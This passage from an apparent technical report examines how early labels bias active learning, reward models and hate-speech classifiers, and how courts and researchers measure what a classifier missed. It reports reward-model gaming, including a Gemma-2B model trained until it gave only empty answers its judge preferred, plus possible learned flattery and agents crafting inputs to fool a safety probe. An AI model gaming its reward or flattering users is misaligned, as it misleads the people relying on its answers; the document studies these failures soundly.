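The labels in the two-feature example came from people who valued accuracy. Real labellers may also have preferences that developers don't want, and time pressure can strengthen them. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which people compared 60,000 pairs of article summaries. The resulting model just copied the first sentences of each article. Its developers thought labellers under time pressure had preferred copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. More comparisons under the same conditions would have reinforced the mistake. A later team improved how it collected comparisons, and with fewer than 100,000 of them, its model wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones.

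The instructions given to the first labellers can matter as much as the number of labellers. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors one or two sentences about each task and had them compare hundreds or thousands of clips, spending three to five seconds on each comparison. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the instructions said to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. Training on these choices worked significantly better than training on labels calculated from the task's official score, apparently because of that instruction. In a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which also helped. A short instruction that left something out could do harm in the same way.

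Researchers, rather than contractors, made some of the comparisons. One researcher labelled two of the robot tasks, and the team labelled new behaviours such as a backflip. On Atari games, training with human labels often gave results similar to training with 40% fewer artificial labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because people made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, or contractors worked at uneven speeds, which concentrated their labels on a narrow range of situations. In the last case, the contractors' working hours would affect which behaviour the first comparisons covered.

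More recent experiments often use models instead of people to make the comparisons, as in the studies by Wolf, Asghari, Oh, Melikidze and their colleagues. This makes large experiments affordable, but a single judge model has only one set of preferences, so it can't show how a varied group of people would differ. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the simulated labeller that made the comparisons also measured the final results. If that labeller rated long answers higher, a language model that learned to write them would appear to have improved.

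### Length and flattery

Eisenstein and colleagues found that learned preferences about length depend on what the training data rewards. Language models trained for good summaries wrote ones that were too long, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote ones that were too short, probably because shorter summaries make fewer claims that could be wrong. In one example from an assistant trained to be helpful, every reward model in an ensemble gave a good score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

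Oh and colleagues recorded a more extreme case in 2026. They trained Gemma-2B with a safety reward model as the judge, and tracked 16 of its answers as training went on:

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205.8 | 0 of 16 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 1 of 16 |
| 200 | 58.6 | 10 of 16 |
| 300 | 4.0 | 15 of 16 |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 |

By the end, the model produced only empty answers, yet the judge preferred them to the original model's answers more than 70% of the time. An empty answer can't contain anything harmful, so a judge trained mainly on safety may lack comparisons showing why an empty answer is usually bad. Comparing the trained model's latest answers with each other would not help much at this point, because a choice between two empty answers provides no information.

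A reward model could learn to favour flattery in the same way as length. If the better answers in the first comparisons also tend to agree with the person asking, the reward model may give weight to agreement as well as accuracy. It would then score a polite correction below a wrong answer that agrees with the person. Labellers may also like being agreed with, in which case new comparisons from the same people would strengthen the preference instead of removing it. None of these experiments measured flattery separately, so they don't show how often this happens or whether it lasts.

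### Changing only the first comparisons

None of these studies changes only the first comparisons and keeps the rest the same. The experiments on selection change how every pair is chosen for the people or judges. Wolf and colleagues repeated most of their runs eight times, and some runs went badly wrong while others recovered. But chance affected many parts of each run, so the differences can't be traced to the first comparisons.

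In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) test a method on simulated control tasks. The method first trains a reward model on a small set of comparisons and records how its weights change. It then limits later learning to a few combinations of weights based on those changes. The first comparisons can therefore restrict what the reward model is able to learn afterwards, however many labels follow. Zhou and Biyik report that the method still works without this initial set, which suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on those comparisons. They didn't compare different initial sets, though, so a misleading set could still be worse than none.

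*Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) also starts from a model that has had some training, then updates it with labels from a simulated expert. It doesn't use language models, and it starts active learning from only that one model.

A direct test could use the two features from the earlier example. Researchers would collect answers that vary in length and accuracy, then build two equal-sized sets of first comparisons. The accurate answer would always be longer in one set, while length and accuracy would vary independently in the other. The runs starting from each set would then use the same prompts, labellers, selection method and number of later comparisons, and researchers would repeat each run several times to allow for chance.

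After each round, the researchers would measure how often the reward model preferred a short accurate answer to a long inaccurate one. If the two runs converged, the first comparisons would have caused only a slow start. If they stayed apart, another pair of runs with later comparisons chosen at random would show whether the selection method was sustaining the bias. They could also restart the language model in some runs and continue from its earlier weights in others, to distinguish a bias in the reward model from learned behavior in the language model.

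## How can one find out what the first labels missed?

Developers usually test a classifier on labelled examples that they kept out of training. This won't reveal a blind spot if the test examples came from the same search as the seed set. A test set gathered with the forum's list of slurs would put recall at about 72.5% when true recall was 60%. If retraining then raised recall on comments with slurs to 95% but left it unchanged on the rest, the test would show 95%, while true recall would be 78%. A bigger test set gathered the same way would still measure recall only on comments with slurs, though more precisely.

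Experienced searchers also overestimate how much they have found. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents about a train accident until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had 20%. About 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, which may be why the searches seemed to be going well.

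### Sampling what the classifier rejected

An *elusion sample* is a random sample of the items a system rejected, which people check to estimate what it missed. Suppose the forum's classifier has caught 4,000 hateful comments and left 1,000,000 comments unflagged. People check 3,000 of the unflagged comments and find nothing hateful. If a share p of the unflagged comments were hateful, the chance of this result would be

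(1 − p)^3,000,

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The forum can therefore be 95% confident that it missed no more than about 1,000 hateful comments, and that recall is at least about 4,000/(4,000 + 1,000), or 80%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no targets, the upper bound is 3 divided by the number of items checked.

At 50 cents a comment this costs $1,500, which is cheap for a guarantee about overall recall. It is much weaker evidence about any one kind of comment. If the million unflagged comments include 200 coded insults, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

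(1 − 200/1,000,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.55.

Even if one does turn up, the checkers will see a single odd comment and may take it for a stray error.

The calculation also assumes that the checkers recognise every hateful comment they review. Grossman and Cormack estimate that two equally qualified reviewers label relevant documents differently about 30% of the time. If the forum's checkers recognise only 70% of hateful comments, the upper bound on missed comments rises to about 1,430 and the lower bound on recall falls to 74%. If none of them recognises a coded insult as hateful, even a larger sample won't reveal that the first labels missed it.

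### What courts have ordered

Lawyers call the rejected documents the *null set*, and courts have been deciding for years when a party must sample it. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc.* (2018), a dispute over the price of a drug, both sides had agreed to search by keyword. The defendants offered to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of document were missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set, large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The federal court in northern Illinois sided with the plaintiffs, noting that the defendants had offered no evidence that sampling would be too expensive. The defendants' offer would have been little help in finding kinds of document that the plaintiffs didn't already suspect were missing.

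A margin of error of 2 percentage points requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. People often misread this margin. Grossman and Cormack point out that the 2% refers to all the documents in the null set rather than to the relevant ones. On a forum where 0.29% of comments are hateful, 2 points is about seven times the share of all hateful comments. The uncertainty depends on what the sample contains. If 48 of 2,400 documents are relevant, the 95% interval runs from 1.48% to 2.65%, or 14,800 to 26,500 missed documents in a null set of a million.

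The same margin appears in a July 2026 agreed order in *James v. Cerebras*, described in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). The parties also expected that no more than 3% of the documents rejected by AI would turn out to be relevant. Grossman and Cormack had already shown why a limit on this share, called the elusion rate, means little on its own. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a review that rejects everything has an elusion rate of 1% and would pass the *Cerebras* limit without finding a single relevant document. The rate becomes informative only when someone converts it into a number of missed relevant documents and compares that with the number found.

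An opponent can also ask to check the labels in the seed set. In July 2026, a judge in California ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a random sample of 300 documents that Uber's reviewers had marked irrelevant in the initial seed set, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). The reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents as relevant. Uber attributed this to broad search terms, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers' idea of relevance was too narrow. If the reviewers had wrongly marked 2% of the rejected seed documents, a sample of 300 would almost certainly include some of the mistakes. But the sample can't reveal a kind of document that never got into the seed set.

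Two days earlier, another order from the same district had reached the opposite result. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which an AI tool made the final relevance decisions and people checked samples of its work. The plaintiffs asked for estimates of what it had missed. The court refused because LinkedIn had already disclosed what the parties' agreement required and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency. This protects companies from speculative requests, but it means the other side needs evidence of a gap to get the measurement that might show one, a problem the *Mallinckrodt* plaintiffs avoided.

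### Weighting an uneven sample

The validation order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) requires more than an elusion sample. When a party uses technology-assisted review, an expert labels 500 documents that the review identified as relevant, 500 that human reviewers rejected, and 2,000 that the software excluded before anyone read them. The samples are mixed together and the expert isn't told which group each document came from, which reduces the risk that earlier decisions influence the new labels.

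Documents in these groups have very different chances of selection, so simply counting the relevant ones would give a misleading answer. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* corrects for this by weighting each relevant document in the sample by the inverse of its selection probability:

estimated total = Σ 1/πᵢ,

where πᵢ is the probability of selecting document i. A document with a 1 in 250 chance of selection stands for 250 documents. The order doesn't use the name, but its formula for recall amounts to the same thing. Here is how it works with invented counts:

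| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Each stands for | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as relevant | 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 20,000 | 500 | 25 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Excluded by software | 500,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 250 | 1,000 |

Estimated recall is 8,000/10,000, or 80%. Without the weights it would be 400/429, or 93%. The estimate also depends heavily on four documents, which account for half of the missing material. If the expert had happened to find eight instead of four, the estimate would be 73%.

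To reduce this uncertainty, a later order, *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), lets the sample of rejected documents grow until the margin of error on recall is 3 points. But it caps the sample at 2,500 documents, so a party with few relevant documents may never reach that margin.

Both orders treat recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but not as proof of one. The lawyers must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important. They may then notice a blind spot that isn't visible in the recall figure, for example if all four documents the software missed concern the same meeting.

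Both orders also assume that the collection was complete. If a party used keywords to remove documents before the review, the sample doesn't cover them. Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling those documents too, because losses compound at each stage. If the keywords, the software and the reviewers each keep 85% of the relevant documents that reach them, only 61% get through all three.

The forum could use the same weights to check more comments where it expects errors. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged comments score between 0.1 and 0.5 and the other 950,000 below 0.1. Checking 2,000 of the higher-scoring comments and 1,000 of the lower-scoring ones would probably turn up more missed hate than checking 3,000 at random, and the weights would keep the estimated total unbiased. But dividing the sample by the model's own scores makes it harder to find hate that the model scores very low. If the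 200 coded insults all score 0.02, the chance of missing every one rises from 55% to 81%.

Dividing the unflagged comments by another feature, such as forum section, can help a lot. If all 200 insults were in one section with 20,000 unflagged comments, a random sample of 300 from that section would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. The forum still has to give comments elsewhere on the site some chance of selection, because weighting can't make up for comments that could never be selected.

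### Testing one kind of case at a time

Subgroup recall is the most direct test for a blind spot, but courts rarely ask for it. Guha and colleagues criticise the usual validation figures for covering all relevant documents together. They worry partly about *hidden stratification*, which can happen when a party trains one model to answer several requests at once and the most common topic outweighs the others. A review that found 800 of 900 documents about one topic and none of 100 about another would still have 80% recall.

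Someone has to name a subgroup before anyone can check whether a classifier fails on it. Silcock and Löwe could see that F1 hid a failure on other religions because they had removed those religions from the seed set themselves, but a forum has no list of what its seed set left out.

It also needs roughly 100 target cases of each kind to measure recall to within about 10 points. If a fifth of hateful comments are coded insults and 0.29% of all comments are hateful, finding 100 coded insults by random sampling would mean labelling about 172,000 comments, which would cost $86,000. The forum would do better to search for examples or have people write them. If the classifier misses 90 out of 100, the forum has found a serious problem, although it still doesn't know how many such comments its users post.

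Grossman and Cormack suggest a way to find subgroups that nobody has named. Reviewers look for common features among the missed documents in the validation sample, then also search the null set for as many different kinds of relevant document as they can think of. Grossman and Cormack argue that this can work very well at low prevalence if reviewers can anticipate what the hard-to-find documents look like. If reviewers can't, they need some way to get new ideas.

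*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes having software learn simple rules that approximate a model's confident predictions, then asking workers to find exceptions. A worker who reads that the forum's classifier treats any comment about vegetables as harmless might remember that some users call an ethnic group by the name of a vegetable.

### Paying people to beat the classifier

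People who use a model's uncertainty to decide which examples to check tend to miss cases where the model is confident but wrong. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* calls these cases *unknown unknowns*.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), paid people to find such cases. The classifiers they studied kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contained hate speech. If a classifier were right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of other pages, people would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page it had missed.

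Getting the incentives right took several attempts. At first, workers submitted web addresses and waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had fooled the classifier, so they couldn't tell how well they were doing. Once the system showed the classifier's answer immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because those were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Attenberg and colleagues then made finding missed hate and finding false alarms separate tasks, had trusted people verify each submission, and paid up to 50 cents per error, with higher payments when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

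For comparison, student interns checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each range of confidence scores. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 9% of the pages the interns checked and 27% of the pages the paid workers submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16% and 25%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that an objectionable page was harmless, while most of the errors in the interns' sample were near misses.

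Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on some of the errors the workers found, and it could classify other errors they had found fairly well, so these errors must have had patterns in common. The same model did poorly on the errors from the interns' sample, which suggests that the two methods were finding different problems.

A company can't use the 27% to estimate how much hate speech its classifier misses, though, because it is the success rate of people who were trying to find errors. Nobody knows the probability that a worker would think of a given page, so the company can't apply Horvitz–Thompson weights. Workers can also all overlook the same thing, especially if none of them belongs to the group an insult is aimed at.

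Developers now use AI for this kind of search. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes conversations meant to fool a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In one version, the agent gets no feedback on its attempts and must test a different hypothesis with each conversation. Paid workers needed feedback to stay interested, but an agent doesn't need that motivation, and without scores it can't settle on one successful trick and repeat it. A separate AI judge then labels each conversation, but if the judge shares the probe's blind spot, it will make the same mistake and the error will go unrecorded.

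In *StepSafe* (2026), directed search added 512 unsafe examples of AI agents' behaviour to a training set, mostly of kinds that rarely occurred in recorded data. The share of reporting faults grew 7.9 times and the share of failures to respond to incidents 3.2 times. However, these gains were within an existing list of categories, and a search confined to such a list can be as limited as a seed set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 7% for identifying unknown risks, mainly because the developer's testers looked for problems within predetermined categories.

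For reward models, people could compare the answers in a random sample of pairs on which the reward model is confident. If it predicts a 95% chance that people will prefer one answer, they should still choose the other about 5% of the time, so a few disagreements are expected. But if people chose the other answer half the time whenever it was short, that would suggest the reward model underrates short answers. Training a language model with the reward model also exposes some errors, because it pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates. This is how Oh and colleagues' model ended up producing only empty answers. Training won't expose good answers that the reward model underrates, because the language model learns to stop writing them.

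### The cost of finding 200 comments

The methods can be compared on the forum's 200 coded insults, hidden among a million unflagged comments. The costs below assume 50 cents for each label:

| Method | Work required | Cost | What the forum learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all unflagged comments | 15,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one insult | $7,500 | Overall recall, and probably a few examples of the insults |
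| Random sample of the right section | 300 labels for the same chance | $150 | How much hate the classifier misses in that section |
| Test of a named subgroup | 100 examples, found or written | $50, plus the time to find or write them | Whether the classifier fails on these examples |
| Paid search for errors | About four submissions checked for each error | About $2.40 per error | Examples of confident errors, but not how common they are |

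The last row uses the 27% success rate from *Beat the Machine*. That rate may include false alarms as well as missed hate, so finding a missed hateful comment could cost more than the row shows. There is also no guarantee that anyone would submit a coded insult.

Still, the differences are large enough to suggest an order for using the methods. The cheap methods depend on knowing where to look, and a paid search is an inexpensive way to get ideas about that. If workers submit several coded insults from the same section, the forum can sample that section to find out how common they are. It would also need a random sample of the whole site to check for problems the workers didn't think of.

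### Why the same labels can't do both jobs

Using the labels from searches and active learning to measure the classifier as well as train it saves money. Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, tested how well this works at Amazon with customer reviews. They simulated a person who labels 200 reviews, ten at a time, and compared the classifier's true F1 on 10,000 separate reviews with the F1 estimated from the person's own labels.

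Search and active learning clearly produced better classifiers when the target class was rare. In one task, the classifier had to recognise reviews of films and television, which made up 6.45% of the collection. Its F1 after 200 labels was:

| How the reviews were chosen | No search | Search for the first examples |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| By uncertainty sampling | 0.67 | 0.72 |

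The person labelling the reviews would have had poor estimates of this progress, and a developer relying on such estimates could abandon a good classifier or trust a bad one. In the three tasks with more common targets, uncertainty sampling led to estimates more than 0.1 below the true F1, probably because the labelled reviews were harder than average. For film and television reviews, the estimates were too high throughout. Searching also made early estimates too high in both tasks that involved product categories.

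It is hard to guess what target cases contain. Five data scientists who knew the collection suggested the search queries, but two of their queries for film and television reviews, "cinema" and "Rotten tomatoes", found no reviews.

Levonian and colleagues tried choosing two of every ten reviews at random and measuring F1 only on those. This reduced the bias, but the estimates became less stable because they depended on 40 reviews, of which only two or three would be about films or television. They also tried an active learning method that reweights its labels to correct the bias. The resulting classifiers were no better than those trained with random sampling, and the estimates of their quality were worse.

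Hateful comments are so rare on the forum that a random sample of 40 would contain none about 89% of the time. The forum therefore needs a separate budget for a much larger random sample, which must be kept out of training. Otherwise the classifier will learn to correct the particular mistakes the sample exposed, and its score on the sample will improve even if it still misses similar comments.

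## What lets a model recover from a poor start, and what does it cost?

If the people running the forum know that its classifier misses coded insults, they can search for more of them, label them and retrain the model. A gap that nobody has noticed is harder to fix, because the remedy has to bring in examples that neither the people nor the current model would have picked. Developers can try to do this before they train the first model or while labelling is under way. Other remedies come later and apply to the labels already collected or to how the model learns from them.

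### Variety before the first model

Searching in several ways doesn't guarantee a representative seed set. *A Large-Scale Active Learning System for Topical Categorization on the Web* (Rajan, Yankov and colleagues, 2010) describes how Yahoo built classifiers to keep advertisements off pages about subjects such as gambling and drugs. Editors wrote a list of search terms for each subject, ran them through a search engine and labelled a sample of the results. This gave between 5,707 and 36,198 labelled pages per classifier. Yahoo then added at least 100,000 harmless pages, mostly from unrelated parts of web directories.

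The classifiers did well on held-back parts of this data and poorly on pages from Yahoo's real advertising traffic. One reason was that editors had labelled pages from the adult sections of certain websites but none from the harmless sections, so the classifiers learned to treat the site's name as a sign of adult content.

Yahoo repaired its classifiers by having editors label pages from real traffic. In each round, the system picked a varied set from the 200 pages nearest the decision boundary and added a few random pages from across the range of scores. Rajan and colleagues report large gains in precision, but they compare the classifiers before and after the whole repair, so the result doesn't show how much the random pages contributed.

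Yahoo's system avoided one form of lock-in by taking its list of usable words from a month of traffic instead of from the seed set. If the list had come from the seed set, and no seed page about alcohol had contained "Budweiser", the classifier could never have learned from that word, however many pages containing it people labelled later. Pretrained language models largely avoid this problem.

The other detail could create a blind spot. For categories such as blogs, which cover every topic, Yahoo had a first classifier score about a million random pages and added those with strongly negative scores to the training data as negative examples. If that classifier gave some kind of blog strongly negative scores, those pages would enter the training data labeled as non-blogs, and no editor would see them.

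Clustering can add variety without any labels. Brangbour and colleagues grouped 10,000 tweets from the Houston area around the time of Hurricane Harvey. Their system first selected tweets to label from the densest, best-separated clusters, then favoured tweets whose labels it could not infer from their neighbours. This found more of the rare tweets about flooding. But the clustering score they used is low for small, outlying clusters, so the first batch is likely to skip the kind of group that a model might miss later. The researchers also used a classifier's predictions in place of human labels, so a relevant tweet that this classifier missed would have counted as irrelevant.

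*DEUCE* (2025) points out that most other remedies for missed clusters need some labels already, so they can't help with a cold start. This makes it more valuable to start with varied examples. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) notes that varied examples help most in the first rounds of training, and that a first set with too much of one class can bias later rounds.

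Synthetic examples are another way to start. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) trains a model on artificial pairs of passages before anyone labels a real pair. The labels are correct because the researchers know exactly how they altered each passage. No comparable procedure exists for hate speech, so someone has to decide which examples to invent.

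A language model can invent some of the examples. In *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025), which uses software engineering data, a language model sees a few randomly chosen examples marked as good or bad and writes new ones that it considers better or worse. This method needs fewer labels, but the first few examples still influence what the model writes. Synthetic data can also do harm. OpenAI found that it made a classifier worse at detecting graphic violence.

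### Giving every comment a chance

Once labelling has started, the simplest remedy is to choose some comments at random, whatever their scores. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that developers can add this to any selection method by having the system pick a random item with a small probability and the method's usual choice otherwise.

Recovery depends on each comment's chance of being selected, which can be tiny even when a sizeable share of the labels goes to random comments. Suppose the forum has 100,000 unlabelled comments, including 500 coded insults, and can label 1,000 of them. If it chooses 100 of those at random, each comment has a 0.1% chance of being in the random sample, and the expected number of coded insults in that sample is 0.5.

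To give every comment a 2% chance of being labeled, the forum would need to label about 2,000 comments at random, which would cost $1,000. It could expect to find ten coded insults, with about a 1 in 24,000 chance of finding none. A group of 50 comments would get one label on average and would be missed about 36% of the time.

Ten labels may still be too few to change the model. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and John Langford addressed this with *importance weighting*. The system labels each item with some probability p, and a labelled item counts 1/p times in training. If each coded insult has a 2% chance of being labelled, each labelled one counts 50 times, so ten of them count as 500, the size of the whole group.

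The example on a line shows what the weights do. Take 10,000 points, so that the overlooked group B has 500. Suppose people label every point in C, where the threshold lies, and every other point has a 2% chance of getting a label:

| Group | Points | Expected labels | Weight of each label | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,500 | 90 | 50 | 4,500 |
| B | 500 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| C | 500 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
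| D | 4,500 | 90 | 50 | 4,500 |

Without weights, a threshold in the middle of C makes 10 mistakes on the labelled points, all in B, while a threshold between A and B makes 250, all in the left half of C. The learner therefore keeps the threshold in C and continues to misclassify B, even though people have correctly labelled ten of its points. With weights, the mistakes in B count as 500 and those in C as 250, so the learner moves the threshold to the gap between A and B, where the true error is lowest.

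If the points in B had no chance of selection, there would be no labelled points to carry the weight. Farquhar and colleagues show how far the weighted estimate of a classifier's average loss then falls short:

expected estimate = true average loss − (1/N) × (total loss on the ignored items),

where N is the number of items in the pool. Counting each mistake as a loss of 1, the threshold in the middle of C would seem to make no mistakes at all, because its 500 mistakes are all in B. Its true error is 5%. The better threshold would show its true error of 2.5% and look worse.

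Large weights add noise. B will usually get between 4 and 16 labels by chance, so its weighted total could range from 200 to 800. If B gets fewer than five labels, which happens about 3% of the time, the learner still chooses the middle of C. A single careless label in B also counts fifty times.

Because of this noise, Beygelzimer and Dasgupta's basic guarantee allows for up to 2/p² times as many labels as passive learning, where p is the smallest chance any item has of being labeled. If p is 2%, that is 5,000 times as many. Their tests needed far fewer. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, a linear classifier trained on weighted labels matched one trained on every label while using less than a third of them. That version set each item's chance by how much the plausible classifiers disagreed about it. A simpler version with decision trees and a minimum chance of 10% needed 65.6% of the labels.

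Farquhar and colleagues found that weights improve simple models such as linear regression, in which every example affects the whole model, but can be useless or harmful for deep networks. A flexible network can learn that B is positive without changing its answers in C, so it depends less on the weights.

*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains why the weights can do harm. A flexible model fits its training examples too closely, which makes its error look smaller than it is. Active learning picks difficult examples, which makes the error look larger. These two biases partly cancel, but weighting removes only the second, so it no longer offsets the first. A forum that fine-tunes a language model should therefore keep the random comments but check whether the weights help before using them in training.

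### Keeping every plausible classifier

The DHM algorithm, which Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni introduce in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, avoids the trap on the line in a different way. It keeps track of every classifier that could still be the best. Items arrive one at a time. If the remaining classifiers give an item different labels, a person labels it. If they all give it the same label, the algorithm uses that label. It drops a classifier once its error exceeds the lowest so far by more than chance is likely to explain.

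On the line, seeds from A and D leave every threshold between them plausible. Uncertainty sampling uses only the middle one, so it treats B's labels as already known. DHM also uses the plausible thresholds on either side of B. These give different labels to the first point that arrives from B, so a person labels it.

The threshold in the middle of C has an error 2.5 percentage points higher than the one between A and B, so DHM drops it once the slack is smaller than that difference. In the ideal case, people label only the points from B and C, about 100 in every 1,000, and the algorithm infers the other labels.

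Some of the filled-in labels may be wrong. But all the remaining classifiers predict each filled-in label, so a wrong one lowers their measured errors equally and doesn't change their ranking. Filling in labels also keeps the training set in the same proportions as the data, so DHM doesn't need weights.

DHM requests more labels than necessary because it is so cautious. Dasgupta explains that the known formulas for the slack often give values that are far too large, so the algorithm keeps too many classifiers. The original paper does guarantee that DHM needs roughly no more labels than passive learning would.

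Dasgupta also tested DHM on artificial data with ten features, using the smallest slack that would keep the best classifier, a value nobody could know in practice. Even with this setting, DHM did no better than passive learning until the error fell to about 8%. After 50 labels, it reached an error that passive learning would need about 500 labels to match. So DHM is better at refining a decent classifier than at getting through a cold start.

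*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) presents a later algorithm that doesn't maintain a set of plausible classifiers, so it needs less computation and is less brittle. Tracking every plausible version of a large neural network is infeasible. Developers can train a small ensemble instead, but its members may all make the same mistake, as happened with reward models.

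### Using clusters and keywords

Dasgupta and Hsu proposed *hierarchical sampling* as another way to recover from a poor start. Software first arranges the unlabelled items in a tree of clusters, with the whole collection at the top and smaller clusters below. People then label random items from a cluster. If the labels are mixed, the method divides the cluster and samples from its parts, and if they are nearly all the same, it samples from other clusters instead.

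The method can choose which cluster to sample, but it must draw items at random within that cluster, and the labels never influence how a cluster divides. These restrictions prevent bias in its estimates of how mixed each cluster is. They also let it reuse a label from a large cluster as a random label for the smaller cluster that contains the same item.

Suppose A and B start out in one cluster. A tenth of its points are positive, so 30 random labels will include at least one point from B about 96% of the time. The method will then divide the cluster because its labels are mixed. But if coded insults make up one in 1,000 comments in a cluster of harmless remarks, 30 random labels will include one only 3% of the time. The cluster will usually look pure and get few further labels.

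The method works well if the missing kind of case forms a fairly large cluster of its own. Dasgupta found that 50 clusters were enough to label 88% of 10,000 handwritten digit images correctly if every image took the most common label in its cluster. Digits suit clustering because images that look alike usually show the same digit, but a coded insult may look just like an ordinary comment about vegetables.

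*D-CALM* (Hassan and Alikhani, 2023) assigns more labels to clusters where the classifier makes more mistakes. If the classifier's error rate is 10% in one cluster and 40% in another, the first gets 10 labels from a batch of 50 and the second gets 40. The method then divides each cluster into one part per assigned label and picks the item the classifier is least certain about from each part, so the batch can't all come from one spot.

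Across eight datasets and five label budgets, the method had a higher F1 than random sampling in 33 of 40 comparisons using BERT, a pretrained language model, and in 26 of 40 using a simpler classifier. It also beat plain uncertainty sampling in 32 of the 40 BERT comparisons.

But D-CALM needs a separate labelled set to estimate the error in each cluster, and Hassan and Alikhani assume this set already exists. For their largest hate speech dataset, it contained 2,400 tweets, while the method chose at most 300 for training. At 50 cents a label, the forum would spend $1,200 on measuring errors to decide how to spend up to $150 on training labels. If the forum gathered the separate set with its list of slurs, the method would detect no errors on coded insults and would not select extra examples of them for labelling.

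*Constrained sampling* needs no extra labels. Velipasaoglu and colleagues used their search for characteristic words to choose which news stories to label. After the first 50 rounds, the system selected uncertain stories only from those that contained at least one of ten such words, and it updated the list of words every round. This method can reach a missed cluster if the stories there share a word with the labelled ones, even if the classifier rejects them.

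Across 43 categories, recall rose by an average of 5.1% in relative terms, so a recall of 50% would become about 52.5%. Precision fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The average hides large differences:

| Category | Relevant stories labelled, ordinary method | Recall, ordinary method | Relative change in recall with constrained sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISLAM | 7 | 0% | None |
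| I36102 | 15 | 6% | None |
| E51 | 67 | 23% | +43% |
| GVIO (war) | 66 | 54% | +28% |
| I42900 | 64 | 47% | −10% |
| GCAT | 101 | 85% | −3% |

For stories about war, recall rose from 54% to about 69%, which closed roughly two-thirds of the gap to a classifier trained on every label. Results did not change in the 15 categories with the fewest relevant examples. They started with five relevant stories and often gained only a handful more, which is probably too few to show which words are characteristic. Results got slightly worse in the three largest categories, apparently because ten words were too narrow a filter for topics that covered about a third or more of the news.

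Coded insults are hard for this method too, because people who use them choose words that don't appear in recognised hate speech. Discriminative active learning doesn't depend on shared words. It found most of the omitted hate in Silcock and Löwe's experiment, but it wasted labels on their easier news task.

### Retraining from scratch

When new labels arrive, developers can retrain the model from its original starting weights or continue from the previous round's weights, which is called a *warm start*. A warm start is faster, but the early labels can then affect the model through its old weights as well as through the training data.

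*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compared image classifiers trained on a full dataset from the start with classifiers given a "warm start", meaning they were trained on a random half of the data and then on all of it. On one standard set of photographs, a deep network reached 78.0% accuracy from scratch and 74.4% with a warm start. On a harder set, the figures were 41.4% and 35.0%, and on pictures of house numbers they were almost the same. Logistic regression lost little accuracy from a warm start on any of the three sets.

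Both kinds of network fitted the training data equally well, so the performance loss showed up only on new images. It was larger when the first batch was smaller, and a short period of early training was enough to cause it. The first half was a random sample, so this problem is separate from a lopsided seed set. A forum whose seed set is small and lopsided could have both problems. *FIRE* (2026) lists small early datasets and noisy labels among the causes of such losses.

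Ash and Adams's remedy, *shrink and perturb*, multiplies every old weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise. Shrinking the weights mostly preserves the model's answers but makes it less confident, so new examples can change it more easily. The method closed the gap in several settings and was still faster than training from scratch.

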